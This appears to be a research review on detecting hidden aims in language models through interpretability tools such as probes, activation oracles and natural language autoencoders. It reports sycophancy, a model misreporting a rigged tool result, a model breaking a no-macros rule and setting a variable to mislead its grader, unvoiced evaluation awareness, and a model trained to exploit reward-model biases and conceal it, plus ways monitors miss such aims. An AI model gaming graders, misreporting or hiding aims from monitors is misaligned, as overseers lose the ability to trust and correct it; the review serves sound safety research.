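| Patching: the opinion starts to affect the answer | from about 12 | Chen and colleagues |
| Patching: pressure from other models takes effect | 14 to 18 | Kumarappan and Mujoo |
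| Patching with swapped labels: the letter appears | 17 | Chen and colleagues |
| Logit lens: the user's letter pulls ahead | 16 to 19 | Wang and colleagues |

The logit lens can't show the user's opinion until it has turned into a preference for an answer letter, so the "late shift" that Wang and colleagues saw is probably the visible end of a process that begins several layers earlier. They call the shift an override, but they also found that the correct answer never takes a clear lead when the user gives an opinion, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' results.

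The results on the two sets of heads are also compatible. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones, which picks out heads that respond to falsehood. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that carry the user's choice. One network can contain both kinds, so silencing the first can increase sycophancy while silencing the second reduces it. The prompts also differ, since the model must judge a claim when asked "Am I correct?" but choose an answer when given a multiple-choice question.

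The studies disagree about whether a model that agrees with a user's mistake has internally registered it as a mistake. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that removing a tiny set of weights made models less sycophantic but also less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The models may therefore partly be treating the user's opinion as evidence and revising their answer, in which case there is no separate, hidden judgment that the user is wrong.

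Findings on authority also conflict. Wang and colleagues found that claims of expertise made almost no difference and that opinions in the third person were less persuasive than those in the first. Feng and colleagues found that, on questions the models had originally answered correctly, attributing the wrong answer to a Stanford professor instead of the user raised Qwen2.5-7B's agreement from 38 to 84 per cent but left Llama-3.1-8B's unchanged. The wording explains some of this, because the user in that comparison said only that the answer "might be" right, but it doesn't explain why the two models reacted so differently.

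Written reasoning gives the model more chances to change its answer. Feng and colleagues divided the reasoning into ten parts and used the tuned lens to compare the model's original answer with the user's at each stage. Sometimes the model leaned towards the user's answer and then returned to its own, and sometimes it did the reverse. On questions the models had originally answered correctly, reasoning reduced how often Llama agreed with the user from 50.5 to 25.1 per cent, but raised the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 8.1 to 17.2 per cent. When the correct answer returns, the model may have worked it out again from the text it had just written, rather than having kept it inside the network as a runner-up.

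## What runner-up answers can reveal about hidden intentions

The tools that look for a discarded "helium" could also look for a lie or a harmful reply that a model represented but did not give. The case for watching runners-up in this way has four steps:

1. Before a model replies, it represents other replies that it could have given.
2. An overseer can read those alternatives.
3. If one of them is harmful, the model nearly gave it.
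4. A model that nearly gave a harmful reply has a harmful aim, which may prevail on another occasion.

Models don't always represent an alternative answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for two diagnoses active at once in the pregnant patient's case. But when a user pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards a wrong answer, the position where the output forms showed little sign of the correct one.

When a model does hold alternative answers, they are becoming easier to read. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, describe an improved Jacobian lens. The original lens averages over many text positions, some of which mostly add noise. The new version groups similar internal states, fits a separate matrix to each group and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably showed the unspoken intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

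It is harder to say what "nearly" means, except at the output. There, if a harmful word has a probability of 2 per cent, a random draw picks it about once in 50 tries, and an overseer can discover this by asking the model many times. A candidate that disappeared in a middle layer has no such probability. It may never have been able to win, like the correct meaning of "bank" that Gemma sometimes computed too late to use. The best evidence of a near miss would be that removing the winning answer makes the model produce the harmful one.

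A runner-up for the next word also doesn't show what the full reply would have been. Suppose someone asks how to pick a lock, and the model's most likely first word is "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and its second most likely is "Sure". A reply that starts with "Sure" could give instructions or ask whose lock it is.

Inferring a harmful aim from a runner-up answer is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that a word, a plan and an intention are the same thing.

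### Words, plans and intentions

A runner-up word is a candidate for a single position. A represented plan concerns text that the model has yet to write, and it shapes the words leading up to that text, as "rabbit" did in the couplet about the carrot. An intention persists across contexts and guides action. For example, a model that intended to promote one company's products would do so in shopping advice, code and news summaries, and if a user ruled out one way of doing it, the model would try another.

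Reading and editing a model's internal state on one input can be enough to establish that it holds a runner-up word or a plan. Establishing an intention requires evidence that the same aim affects what the model does across many unrelated conversations.

A model can also represent a harmful reply without being inclined to give it. Language models learn by predicting text of all kinds, so a model that continues a thriller has to represent what the poisoner will say next. A model that checks an email for fraud will represent deception because the email is deceptive. A model that refuses a request has to recognise what it is refusing. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, features for harm and refusal helped keep Claude from giving correct answers to users who had stated a harmful purpose. An overseer who saw only the harm features might have suspected the model instead of the user.

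The opposite error is to miss a real intention because it leaves no trace in the network's activity when someone looks. An aim that applies only in certain situations can exist in the weights as a tendency to respond in a particular way, and produce no distinctive activity until such a situation arises. Even then, the activity may appear at only a few positions or layers. Models that reason in vectors instead of text are harder to check because they leave fewer written steps to compare with a reading of their internal activity.

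### What the scores of other words disclose

An overseer without access to the middle layers may still see some of the final logits, since several companies' interfaces show the scores of the 20 most likely tokens. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much information these scores contain. They showed three models a picture of simple objects, asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" and told them to reply in one word. They then trained probes to recover facts about the picture that a yes or no doesn't express. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

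| What the probe reads | Object's colour | Object's size | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Full internal state at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "No" at every layer, by tuned lens | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits of "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Final logits of about 70 tokens | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
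| The same, with only the top 20 visible | 45% | 66% | 1.58 |

Most of this information has nothing to do with rival answers. The only serious answers are yes and no, and their final scores show little about the object. The probes recover its colour and size from small differences among the scores of dozens of other tokens, so they are reading what the model has encoded about the picture in general. They also need labelled examples, which nobody has for an unknown hidden aim. Here, about 100 queries were enough to beat guessing, and accuracy levelled off at around 5,000.

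Fedzechkina and colleagues also tracked the competition between yes and no through the layers, using everyday photographs. The leading answer switched more often when they distorted the picture or when the object was inconspicuous. Under heavy distortion, yes often still led in the middle layers, although the output moved towards no. The discarded "yes" is a real runner-up here, but it reflects a poor view of the object and is not evidence about the model's aims.

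### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if hidden aims are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 involves a hidden aim, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The table shows the results for a million conversations.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real hidden aim | 100 | 90 |
| No hidden aim | 999,900 | 9,999 |
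| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags mark real cases, or about 0.9 per cent. Catching all 100 real cases would raise this share to 1 per cent. Cutting the rate of false flags from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would raise it to about 47 per cent, so reducing false flags matters far more than catching the remaining real cases.

A flag still raises the chance of a real aim from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. That may justify a closer look, if it is practical to repeat 10,000 times. A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a story about a con man sets off both, their agreement is little evidence of a real aim.

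Detecting whether a model has a hidden aim at all should be easier than identifying which conversations it affects, because an intention persists and its traces should recur. If an aim were active in 5 per cent of conversations, the same detector would flag about 5.5 per cent of all conversations instead of 1 per cent. Comparing a few hundred conversations with those of a similar model without the aim would probably reveal the difference.

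### A probe for deception

Linear probes are among the detectors that need the least computation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with simple material, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes in more realistic situations, including one in which the model conceals insider trading and one in which it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies.

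That is better than the detector in the example, but if only 1 conversation in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 in 100 flags would still be false. The ordinary conversations also had nothing to do with deception, and the probe would probably flag fiction, role play and advice about fraud more often. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider its performance insufficient for a robust defence.

The probe detects a general state, roughly "this reply is deceptive". It doesn't identify the honest reply the model could have given, so it can't find a runner-up. A deceptive reply in one of these tests is also weak evidence of an intention, because the scenario supplies the motive.

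### Turning internal states into sentences

Other tools produce text that an overseer can read directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them. In their example, a model has learned to play a version of Taboo in which it must get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle reveals both the word and the model's goal. The word resembles a runner-up because the model represents it but avoids saying it, while the goal is a more general state. Both matter throughout the game, so they should be easier to find than an aim that applies only occasionally.

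An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the internal state and answers from that text. For example, if the model had already given the hint "it has bark and leaves", the oracle could recover the hint and guess the word from it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that oracles are also sensitive to the wording of the question, which shifted the scores of their own oracles by about 10 per cent in either direction. A question such as "Is the model lying?" suggests an answer that the oracle can elaborate on without finding any evidence in the state.

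Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no question. It consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser, turns an internal state h into a written description z. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

If the reconstructor can rebuild the state from the description alone, the description must contain much of the same information. The trained NLAs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation between states. The missing part could include runner-up answers, because a verbaliser can leave out a weakly represented answer with little effect on the reconstruction error.

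The descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce contain many false statements, although Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than details, and that claims repeated at several positions were more reliable. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of what the model represents.

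### Rival answers, plans and suspicions

NLAs can detect a plan that a model represents. In the carrot couplet, the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit" before Claude Opus 4.6 began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, then converted both versions back into states and added the difference to Claude's state at the line break. The edit worked about half the time, making "mouse" and "house" the most common endings.

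The evidence on rival answers is less clear. In one test, a user asked Claude for a random odd number, but instructions given before the conversation included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions referred to both odd and even replies before Claude had committed to either, which is unsurprising because the prompt mentions both. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and steered Claude with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. Claude's representation of the reward therefore influenced its choice, although the behaviour was fragile and did not recur on Anthropic's public interface.

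A rival answer can easily be mistaken for evidence of a lie. In another test, researchers had Claude use a tool to calculate a sum whose answer is 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph showed that it had worked out the answer in advance, and that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably conclude that Claude was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive, although an automatic search for the word "deception" would still have flagged the case.

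A training record from Claude Mythos Preview gives better evidence of a deceptive purpose. The task forbade macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. This looks like a plan that guided an action, but a single episode can't establish an intention.

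A state can also persist and guide behaviour without being an intention in any useful sense. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. In five of these conversations, the descriptions kept referring to that language long before Claude used it. The likely cause was training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

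The largest test of NLAs examined whether Claude represents its situation as an evaluation. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random positions in each conversation and counted the conversation if any description mentioned being in a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5 per cent of conversations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never expressed such a suspicion in writing. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the descriptions reflect what Claude represents.

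The method made both kinds of error. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. Taking many readings per conversation makes false alarms more common. If each reading had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, taking 50 readings would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of conversations.

On a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the method found less suspicion than Claude had expressed in writing, partly because it covered only 50 positions in a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of positions next to the written suspicion gave no sign of it. A description that doesn't mention a hidden aim is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

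### Auditing a model with a known secret

Researchers can test detection tools more rigorously on a model whose hidden aim they chose themselves. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal doing so. It also exploited biases outside those 47, which suggests it had a general aim and not just a list of habits.

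Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three discovered it. Those three could inspect the model's internal activity and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the exercise on a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an AI agent as the investigator. To succeed, the agent had to find that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases. With an NLA, it sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. Sparse-autoencoder features didn't reliably help. They included one for chocolate in recipes but none for the biases of reward models in general, so the agent could use them to learn what the model was about to do but not why.

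The result also depended on which part of the network the researchers examined. An NLA just before the middle mentioned reward-model biases in general, while NLAs two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. Someone who used only the later NLAs would have found the habits without discovering the aim behind them.

This success has a simpler explanation than the verbaliser reading an active intention. The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned the contents of the invented documents. Its descriptions may draw partly on that knowledge as well as on the state it receives. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to learn the secret, but it weakens the evidence that the aim was active in a given conversation. The documents also described the biases in words, which gave the verbaliser ready-made phrases. An aim that arose by accident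 during training might have no such phrases.

### From research to monitoring

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every internal state, and its developers consider it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes need much less compute, but they detect only what they were trained to detect. An overseer could use a probe to choose conversations and an NLA to examine a few positions in each, but any aim the probe missed would never reach the NLA.

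Research teams have nevertheless moved towards this kind of work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has turned from reverse-engineering networks to more direct work on safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so an overseer who reads only the text sees less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Another reason is that researchers need to explain unwanted behaviour after it happens, and the explanation often depends on what the model represented when it acted.
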